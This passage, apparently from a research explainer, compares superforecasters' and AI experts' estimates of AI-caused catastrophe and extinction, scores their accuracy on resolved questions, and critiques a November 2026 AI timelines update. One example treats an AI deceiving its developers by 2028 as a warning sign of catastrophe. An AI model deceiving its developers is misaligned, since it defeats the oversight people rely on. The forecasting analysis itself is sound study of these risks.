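| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
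| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument changed few minds. Most of the disagreement also remained when a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell only from about nine to six, which suggests that the groups did not disagree mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

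The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no clear evidence that it beat the trend rule.

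Both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

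Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because all four results have largely the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. The true figure is much lower, perhaps not far above the largest single ratio. Outside AI, both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off on each. In all six cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

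Participants' short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Some link might appear with more questions, but there is reason to expect a weak one. Many of the 38 questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, so a forecaster could do well by expecting past patterns to continue. That skill is little use for judging whether something unprecedented will happen by 2100.

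### Choosing questions that would change minds

Forecasters can learn more from the questions they are able to score if they choose them carefully. A conditional question asks how probable one thing is if another happens, for example how probable an AI catastrophe is by 2100 if an AI deceives its developers in some specified way by 2028. If the probability would be nearly the same without the deception, finding out whether the deception happens would tell forecasters little about the risk of catastrophe.

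Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and is considering two possible warning signs:

| | Chance of seeing it | Risk if seen | Risk if not seen | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point |
| Sign B | 10% | 46% | 6% | 7.2 points |

In both rows, the two possible risks average 10% when weighted by their chances, as they must if the person is consistent. Asking about sign B is still much more useful, even though it will probably not appear. If two people disagree, the most useful questions are those whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. To identify these questions, each person has to state beforehand what risk they would assign after each possible answer.

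One question already in the tournament, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, shows how lopsided such tests can be. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

The wording of a forecasting question matters as much as the probability assigned to it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who approve of forecasting AI milestones, cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree, because the question defines intelligence by performance in graduate exams. For the same reason, they think policymakers would learn very little from the answer.

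### A forecast revised in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

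The main evidence they cite is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If one of them had previously given 25% to arrival by the end of 2027 and now gives 60%, the odds have risen from 1 to 3 to 3 to 2, so the new evidence would have to favour early arrival by 4.5 to 1. That is a lot of support to get from one estimate, especially since METR's own estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was very uncertain and research would presumably speed up at some point on a slower timeline too. Someone who thought the evidence favoured early arrival by 2 to 1 would go from 25% to 40%. Their agreement adds little if they are all relying on the same estimate.

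Still, events could soon show the forecast to be wrong, which is a merit the case for doom mostly lacks. If 2027 ends without such an AI and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecast was probably wrong. If it came true, that would be strong evidence about how fast AI develops but much weaker evidence that AI will be fatal. Based on the tournament's 2022 figures, a typical superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 to only about 1%.
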